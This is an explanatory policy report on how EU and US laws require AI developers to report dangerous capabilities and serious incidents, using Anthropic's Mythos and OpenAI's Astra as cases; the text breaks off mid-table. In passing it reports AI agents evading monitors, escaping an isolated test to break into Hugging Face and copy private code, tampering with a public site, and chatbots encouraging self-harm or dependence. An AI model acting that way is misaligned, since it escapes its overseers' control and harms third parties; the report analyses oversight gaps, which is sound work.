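Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026). The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every main operating system and browser. Several of the flaws were decades old.

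Anthropic gave a group of technology and security firms, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could repair their software first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). It also published a system card, a long document on the model's test results and risks.

Anthropic told the government about Mythos before it told the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and senior officials, and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Çelebi (2026).

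But a briefing is much less useful to a cyber defense agency than access to the model. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) cited a report that access was imminent. Anthropic could choose which agencies to brief and which to give access, since no law specified who should receive either.

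On 28 April, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) warned public bodies to repair their software faster. The center is part of the office that receives reports under California's frontier AI law, yet the bulletin cites only published information from Anthropic, two security companies and Reuters, and it dates the preview a week late. The state may still have had private information, since a public bulletin would probably leave it out.

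The bulletin also mentions that three people had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a supplier's systems. Whether that intrusion was a reportable security incident would depend on whose systems and data they reached, not on the model's ability to attack every major operating system.

California law probably required some documentation of Mythos. It defines deployment to include giving a model to third parties for their own use, so sharing Mythos with partners was arguably enough to require a published report. The early briefings and the decision to give software makers access first were voluntary.

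Both cases are known because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI reported its finding within a day, so developers can report quickly, but there is no way to tell from these cases how often developers keep such findings to themselves.

### Duties that come closest

Some laws require developers to write down what they know about a model's dangers. The table compares these duties with a GDPR breach notification.

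| Duty | What starts it | When it is due | What it contains | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach notification | A personal data breach | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | What happened, who is affected and the remedies | Data protection authority |
| California internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence |
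| California transparency report | Release of a new frontier model | At or before release | A description of the model and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | The public |
| EU notification of a model with systemic risk | The model meets the legal criteria, usually through the computing power used to train it | Within two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the criteria | European Commission, which publishes a list of such models |
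| Model report under the EU's Code of Practice | Sale in the EU, and later changes that undermine the earlier assessment | By the time of sale, with a short extension possible; regular updates for the most capable models | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable | The Commission's AI Office |

#### California's internal-use summaries

Section 22757.12(d) of California's Business and Professions Code applies to "large frontier developers", those that earn more than $500 million a year. It imposes the only US state duty in the table that covers a model before release, which is when developers made the most important findings about Astra. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* reproduces the section and links to the portal for submitting the summaries it requires.

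The summaries are a slow way to deliver a warning because of their schedule. Suppose a developer sends its summary on 31 July and discovers a week later that its model can attack well-protected systems. The next summary is due on 31 October. Astra was released four weeks after the first warning, so a model on the same timetable would have been available to customers for almost two months before the state received anything.

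The content depends on the developer's judgment. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Astra's abilities seem close to that description. Its developer could still conclude that the risk from internal use is small because the model runs in an isolated environment, and summarize the assessment in a few reassuring lines.

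The duty also covers "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed a model has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them gives companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them badly. They also criticize state laws that restrict officials from sharing internal-use assessments. If a summary showed a danger to national security, a state agency might be the only public body that knew, and it would probably lack the staff and authority to respond.

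#### The EU's notification and model reports

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which the developer can calculate before training ends. The notification can arrive earlier than any other document in the table, possibly before anyone has tested the finished model. But it only places the model in a category, so the notifications for two models trained with the same computing power would be much the same even if only one model could take over a browser.

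The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A signatory's model report includes evaluation results and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the kind of detail a regulator would need to judge a capability finding. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to think that argument no longer holds, so it might have to tell the AI Office if it discovers a dangerous ability in a model already on sale. This update is the nearest thing in current law to a report of a capability finding.

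If a model is still in development, its developer can wait until the sale to report the same finding. In Astra's case, this means the AI Office was not entitled to the full report on 7 August. For Mythos, it is unclear whether a preview for selected partners counts as a sale in the EU. The Commission ended up negotiating with Anthropic for access to the model. On 1 June, almost two months after the announcement, it confirmed an agreement, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

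### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

Documentation requirements are useful only if companies complete the documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of not doing so. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a public analysis alleging at least three violations that year.

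California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. It includes risk tiers for cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice tells every signatory to assess the same four systemic risks. According to Forlini, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category. It had not published a tier for any of the next three releases (GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra).

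OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its risk management and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had published evaluations of all these models under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating.

This answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, where readers learned more from the Critical rating than they would have from a tier number. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess that category. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence, including Astra's ability to evade its monitors, but a tier would have obliged it to state how serious it considered that evidence and to apply the safeguards it had promised for that tier. Whether leaving out the tiers broke the law depends on how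 a court reads OpenAI's framework.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous. A company can write its own rules vaguely, and the law gives outsiders no direct way to settle what they mean.

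Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of unfair business practices and public nuisance, based on how the company tested models it knew to be dangerous. These claims are separate from the issue of the missing risk tiers.

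### The federal requirement and its repeal

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that would have covered both findings. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the federal government. They had to describe their training plans and how they protected their models' weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to cover any tests of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Mythos and Astra were very likely above the order's computing threshold, in which case Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to report these results.

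The Commerce Department began collecting information under the order in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. A quarterly report could have arrived too late for a model like Astra, but the government would have had a legal right to the results.

Two papers from 2024 proposed more permanent arrangements. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, argued that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, because developers hold most of the evidence about new risks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, borrowed from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. Anyone who found evidence of a dangerous capability would send it to a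 central coordinator, by a mandatory or a voluntary route. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for the threat, to give them as much time as possible before other models had the same ability. Anthropic's early access program for Mythos did something similar, except that Anthropic chose the defenders.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. Its opening example is a laboratory that finds a new dangerous capability and has to decide whether to tell the public, tell the government privately, or fix the problem and say nothing.

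Trump restored part of the older system by executive order on 2 June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement. The order created classified tests run by the NSA and the review that Astra went through (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). It imposed no licensing or approval requirement (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The review begins when a company is preparing a release, so it would not necessarily cover a dangerous model that the company keeps for its own use.

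Later that month Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with the missing trigger. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers of designated models would have seven days to report certain discoveries to the Commerce Department. These include abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. For the most serious reports, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

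Three broader federal bills were under consideration by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a program for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. The government could then discover dangers without waiting for a report, although most of that bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

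### Objections to reporting capabilities

One objection to reporting is that a document explaining how a model breaks into a browser would be valuable to criminals, and a government office holding many such documents would be an obvious target. Arnold and Llerena accept that hazardous information and trade secrets can leak, and they want clear rules on confidentiality. They also argue that outside experts learn a great deal from public accounts of safety failures. Moran's bill includes protections for sensitive and classified information. The Astra announcement suggests that the risk is manageable, since OpenAI told the public what the model could do without explaining how to repeat its attacks.

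A reporting duty could also discourage developers from testing, and this objection is harder to answer. California's lawsuit may discourage them further, because the state's case relies on OpenAI having known that its models were dangerous. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum testing requirements, so that companies could not avoid reporting by not testing. They would also let companies combine and anonymize reports, so that those that test most thoroughly are not penalized for it. They favor reports at regular intervals, which would spare companies a rush of testing just before a release.

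Minimum testing requirements seem more essential for some abilities than others. OpenAI has a commercial reason to measure Astra's hacking skills because it sells them to defenders, but it has much less commercial reason to find out how well a model can hide from its monitors.

The last objection is that some reports may be false alarms. Evaluations are uncertain, as OpenAI's worry about its perfect test score shows, and developers may exaggerate a danger that also advertises their product. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. The Next Web concluded that Mythos was real but also partly "theatre". Detecting one flaw is a narrower skill than finding thousands and building attacks on them, but a regulator with only the company's account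 would have struggled to judge how new the ability was.

Moran's bill would let a company file an incomplete first report and correct it later, and would have the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and outside experts. O'Brien and colleagues would have the coordinator sort the reports, so that defenders would see only the ones that mattered. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators drop categories of event once they understood them well. The Astra case is a fair test of whether early reports are worth the uncertainty. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If further tests had put the model below that level, the government would have spent some weeks on unnecessary preparation. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later and released the model two days after that, so anyone who had waited for certainty would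 have had only those two days to prepare.

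## What the EU AI Act requires to be reported

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines by the harm an AI system led to, whether or not there was a security failure. If a chatbot's replies contribute to a death, the incident can qualify even if the conversations stayed private and the servers kept running.

Two groups of providers have reporting duties based on this definition. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report to national authorities. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report to the AI Office, the part of the European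 Commission that supervises such models. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, so for now the duty on model providers is the one that matters in practice.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act as amended, lists them. In summary, they are:

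- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

A data leak can be reportable, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. But it is only one of several possible harms, and the others can be reportable without a leak.

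The definition is narrower than the security-based triggers in some respects. NIS2 covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, while the AI Act requires the harm to have happened. Limb (b) also requires the disruption to be "irreversible", which excludes many incidents. If a faulty AI system blacked out a city until engineers restored power later that evening, the grid operator would have to report it under NIS2, but the blackout might not meet limb (b). It would meet limb (a) if a patient at home died because her ventilator stopped.

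The definition also does not make every bad answer reportable. A customer paid late fees and lost a new home after the bank's chatbot denied that a hardship scheme existed. The AI Act does not require the bank's data to have been compromised, but the loss would have to amount to "serious harm to property", or the answer would have to infringe a law that protects fundamental rights, and neither seems likely.

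The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems cause harm through a person who relies on them. The Commission published draft guidance on the definition on 26 September 2025, with a reporting template and a consultation that ran until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft's example of indirect causation is a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor who relies on the reading to treat the patient wrongly. The draft also counts misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behavior as possible malfunctions. On that reading, a model can malfunction even if nobody has altered it, whereas it is unresolved whether an unaltered model's failure can compromise "integrity" under NIS2.

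Companies wanted the guidance because the Act leaves much of the definition open. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports broad industry criticism of its vague or undefined terms. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, so the draft was late. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after 22 May 2026, says the Commission had not yet published one, and none seems to have appeared since. Companies therefore seem to have only the draft, which does not bind a court.

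### Deadlines for high-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text, the latest date depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states
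- 10 days if someone has died
- 15 days in other cases

These periods run from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident or, where applicable, the day the deployer does. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital.

The 10-day and 15-day limits are longer than the GDPR's 72 hours, which is reasonable because it takes longer to work out why a patient died than to confirm that a file is missing. The limits are meant to stop a provider from investigating the cause indefinitely before it reports, but they may be less effective than they appear because causation is part of the definition of a serious incident. A software company that knows a patient has died, but does not yet suspect its software, could say that it is not aware of a serious incident. For deaths, the Act partly addresses this by requiring a report as soon as the provider suspects a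 causal relationship.

The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would matter a great deal for a chatbot, because the provider might otherwise retrain the model within days and make the original behavior hard to reproduce.

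The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. Medical device makers and some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties report only incidents that concern fundamental rights.

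### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, leaves the article unchanged but removes nearly everything it could apply to until December 2027. The law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Article 73 binds providers of "high-risk AI systems", and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Article 6 is in Chapter III, Section 1. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter, except one paragraph about guidelines, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Until those dates, no classification rule is in operation, so it is hard to see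 who could be a provider of a high-risk system.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to the provider of a high-risk system placed on the market before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This limit covers the whole Act except the bans on certain practices, so it includes the incident reporting duty in Article 73. The limit would matter even if a hiring tool counted as high-risk whether or not Article 6 applies, on the grounds that Annex III already lists the sensitive purposes and the tool is high-risk in the ordinary sense of the word. The Omnibus does not spell out this effect on incident reporting, and a court could disagree, but Article 6 and Article 111(2) lead to the same result.

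Because of the exemption for existing systems, reporting will not start everywhere in December 2027. A hiring tool that a company sells today could stay outside Article 73 for years if its design does not change significantly. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, extend the exemption to further units of the same type and model sold after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI systems change often, and an update that retrains the model might well count as a significant design change, so the exemption may matter less for them than for machines. However, it gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

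The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone design requirements, since providers cannot easily build to standards that do not exist, but a much weaker reason to postpone the reporting of deaths caused by an AI system. The lack of national authorities is more relevant to reporting, because providers need somewhere to send their reports.

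The delay also affects the supporting rules. Deployers' duty to tell providers about serious incidents is in Chapter III, Section 3, so it now starts in December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, which is how providers are supposed to notice incidents after a sale. For AI in machinery, such as the safety system of an industrial robot, the Omnibus moves the requirements into the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must write rules under that law that reflect Article 73 and apply by 2 August 2028.

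### Article 75(1a) and the AI Office

The Omnibus also changes who will receive some of the reports. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X. The main exceptions are for regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

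Article 75(1a) requires providers of high-risk systems in this group to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The deadlines and most of the other rules in Article 73 stay the same. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. Ordinarily, the report would go to the country where the harm occurred. Suppose a company with a representative in Ireland sells an exam-grading system built on its own model, and the system fails pupils in Poland because of their ethnic origin. The company would have to tell the AI Office, which would have to tell Ireland. Article 75(1a) does not require anyone to tell Poland, although Poland might still be told under the Act's general duties of cooperation.

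This paragraph concerns only high-risk systems, so it too applies to almost nothing yet. The AI Office's new powers of investigation, however, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office can demand access to an AI system, order a company to keep its records, inspect premises in the EU and question staff. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on a company that does not cooperate.

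These powers can already support the rules in force, including the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The AI Office could therefore investigate a manipulative chatbot under its supervision without an incident report, provided it has reasonable grounds for suspicion from another source.

One possible source is a set of tools that the AI Office introduced for complaints and tips. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three. Insiders can report anonymously, which matters for failures that only a developer's staff can see. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. The general complaints tool is open to individuals, but it excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a bereaved parent could not use it to complain that such a provider failed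 to report a death.

### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

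The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the Code of Practice does. The Code also calls for updates, which Article 73 does not require on any schedule. The Commission published a separate reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The table compares the two tracks, using the summary of the Code in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

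| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
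| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| In force in December 2026 | Formally, but with almost nothing to apply to | Yes, for companies that signed |

The 5-day category, which covers cybersecurity breaches, is the Code's most important addition for loss of control. None of the four parts of Article 3(49) mentions such breaches. An agent that breaks into a company and copies its source code may not have killed anyone, stopped any infrastructure or damaged any property in the usual sense. The Code requires the model's developer to report the breach, whereas the security-based regimes put the duty on the victim.

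However, the category has a weak legal basis. The Code is voluntary, and the Omnibus's recitals say that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give signatories a presumption of compliance with the Act. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that a break-in with none of the four harms is not a serious incident, so Article 55 does not require a report. The Commission could reply that a break-in harms property or infringes data protection law, but that argument would depend on what the agent took.

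The definition also fits models badly because Article 3(49) refers to an incident of an AI system, meaning a working product, while Article 55 binds the company that made the model. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on another firm's model and the assistant causes harm, the model's provider has the duty to report it, but the travel company has the records. The provider can report only if it learns of the harm and can tell that its model contributed.

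### Near misses

A near miss is not a serious incident, because the reportable harm did not happen. An example might be an agent that starts copying a model's weights to an outside server but loses the connection halfway through. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the Code mentions them three times. A signatory must consider them when it identifies systemic risks. If they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory may also have to reassess its whole safety framework or update its report on a particular model.

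Hennis, who writes for a company that trains businesses in AI compliance, compares this to a two-tier system, with a high threshold for reporting an event and a much lower one for tracking it. Companies do not have to tell a regulator about events they only track. The AI Office would learn of a near miss mainly through an updated model report, and the provider decides whether the event is worrying enough to require an update. If the provider decides it is not, the information stays inside the company.

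In May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board. Nobody outside the company was known to have been harmed by then, so this was a near miss at most. The staff who later handled the security alerts did not know how significant the team's observations were, and without that knowledge a company cannot judge a near miss well.

The provider has similar discretion over actual incidents. It decides whether its model probably contributed to a death and whether someone's distress was serious enough to count. Some discretion is unavoidable, since only the company has the logs and the law can't describe every case in advance. But the AI Office can review a decision not to report only if it learns of the event in another way. The Code suggests that signatories monitor public forums, social media and software repositories for signs of how people use their models, which could help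 both providers and the AI Office. Hennis notes that such a search might have found the OpenAI agents on DseWiki, the German programming site, before outside researchers did.

### Reports that OpenAI has filed

OpenAI has disclosed at least two incidents to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, write that it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office as well as to the public. The other disclosure was its report on the German site. In September, according to Hennis, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they intended to take. The Commission was examining OpenAI's report and had not announced any enforcement. By early December, no provider seems to have been fined for a late or missing incident report.

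Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file the second report. The DseWiki incident killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and pages full of agents' messages would be hard to describe as serious harm to property. The attempts to tamper with the site might count as a cyberattack under the Code, but it is debatable whether they were a serious breach.

A company might still prefer to report in a doubtful case. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing less risky. OpenAI had also just told the public that it needed to disclose more, so reading the definition narrowly would have looked bad. These motives are plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed them. A company whose agents nobody had caught would feel less public pressure to report.

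The Commission has not said which article OpenAI filed the DseWiki report under, and the date it arrived is still not public. The report may have been late if the episode was a serious incident, since OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks, but otherwise no deadline applied. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was a serious incident, and other developers cannot learn from the case what the Commission counts as one.

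### Four cases

The table shows the likely result of applying both tracks to each case, assuming the harm occurs in the EU and the model provider has signed the Code.

| Case | High-risk track, once it applies | General-purpose model track, today |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Not reportable, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk | Reportable if the provider reasonably suspects a link and the model has systemic risk |
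| A hiring tool discriminates against women | Reportable | Doubtful; only if the tool uses such a model and its provider finds out |
| Users slowly become dependent on a chatbot | Not reportable, for the same reason as the first case | Probably not reportable as an incident |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Not reportable | Probably reportable; less certain if the model is unreleased |

#### A suicide after conversations with a chatbot

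Adam Raine's case falls outside the Act on its dates alone, because he died in April 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models began that August. Those duties would be in force if a teenager in Lyon died in 2027 after similar conversations with a similar product.

Death is the first harm in the definition, and "indirectly" covers a chatbot that encourages a person to act. Causation is hard to prove. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and a company could likewise deny that its chatbot caused the death of the boy in Lyon. But a signatory has to report when it reasonably suspects a causal link, well before a court would find one. If the company's own systems had flagged hundreds of the boy's messages for self-harm and the chatbot had discouraged him from talking to his family, the company would struggle to argue that it had no reasonable suspicion. The 10 days would start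 when the company learned of his death, which might be the day his parents wrote to it.

If the boy had used a companion app built on a small model, neither track would apply, because the app is not on the list of high-risk uses and the model would be too small to count as a systemic risk. Yet a small company's companion app may be more dangerous to a lonely teenager than a large company's general chatbot, because it is designed to keep him talking.

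#### A discriminatory hiring tool

For example, a recruitment company in Vienna might sell software that ranks job applications and has learned to give lower scores to women who took a career break after having a child. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to work, so the rankings can lead to an infringement under limb (c), and recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. Article 73 was written for cases like this. The vendor would have 15 days to report, or possibly only 2 if the harm affected applicants in several countries and so counted as a widespread infringement.

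Before December 2027, the vendor has no such duty. After that, it has one only if it sells a new tool or significantly changes the old one. If the software runs on a large general-purpose model, the model's provider must already report infringements it knows about, but the vendor does not have to tell the provider.

Even with the reporting duty in force, someone would have to notice that a hiring system favored men or women. A rejected applicant does not see the other candidates' scores, and the employer sees only a ranked list. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares results for men and women across many vacancies, and the reporting deadline does not start until then.

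#### Dependence that builds up over months

The standing condition, a continuing harm spread over many users, is difficult to fit into the definition even though the harm may be real. The Code counts serious harm to mental health, but the definition also requires an "incident or malfunctioning". A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for logging off may be working as its maker intended, which makes "malfunctioning" doubtful, and eight months of ordinary conversations are not an incident in the usual sense.

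Signatories may group several similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This would help a provider that learns of fifty suicides with the same apparent cause. It wouldn't help with slow dependence, which has no earliest case from which to count the deadline.

The Code's other documents suit this problem better. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so a company that finds growing dependence among its users may have to discuss it in its report on the model. The AI Office would then learn of the trend without the company having to identify the day it began. This would happen only if the company looked for dependence and treated it as manipulation. The requirement does not cover small companion apps.

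#### The Hugging Face intrusion

It is doubtful that the incident qualifies as serious under the four harms alone. No death or lasting disruption of infrastructure was reported, and it is unclear whether the copying of private code by OpenAI's agents counts as serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, limb (c) might apply. The Code's 5-day category fits much better because the event was a cyberattack by the provider's own models. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so the deadline would have been 25 July.

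The Act may not have applied to the test at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market", but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it had designed an isolated test, and that the agents' escape did not turn it into a real-world one. The Commission could answer that the agents attacked a real company, whatever OpenAI had planned. If any of the models involved was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could make the simpler argument that the exclusion did not cover the test because it came after that model's release.

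Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, a developer might train a more capable model, use it only inside its American offices, and find that it has broken into a hospital's network during a test. If the model has never been on the EU market, the developer can argue that the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers all of this activity. The Code is meant to cover a model's whole life cycle, including development, but it is unclear whether a voluntary code can extend a duty to activity that the Act excludes. The Act may therefore be least certain to apply to the newest models, which developers test before anyone outside the company can use them.

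## What the US state frontier AI laws require to be reported

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers some events in which no data leaked and no service failed, so these laws go beyond cybersecurity and privacy reporting laws. But most of the definition applies only after someone has died or been injured.

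California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, announcing a 72-hour limit for incident reports and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party safety audits.

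According to Arnold and Llerena, the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of mass harm. Hochul then negotiated changes that aligned the law with California's, so any gap in California's wording is now a gap in all three states.

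### Which developers and models the laws cover

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places the reporting duty on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a developer could have to report incidents to the EU's AI Office but not to California.

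Any developer with a large enough model has to report critical safety incidents, regardless of its revenue. Only developers that earn more than $500 million a year also have to publish a safety framework, which must explain how they identify and respond to these incidents.

A company that builds products on another firm's model has no duty to report, even if it adapts the model, unless its own computing use exceeds the threshold. The hospital, bank or companion app that deals directly with the injured person is therefore usually exempt, and the model's developer may never hear of the case. For smaller models, the law only encourages developers to report.

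The duty covers any of the developer's frontier models, released or not, and the report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. California's law thus avoids the doubt in the EU about testing before a model reaches the market. However, a model partway through training may not have used 10^26 operations yet, in which case it is not a frontier model.

### The four categories

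An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four categories. For each category, the last column gives an invented example of a serious event that the category would not cover.

| Category | What must happen | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
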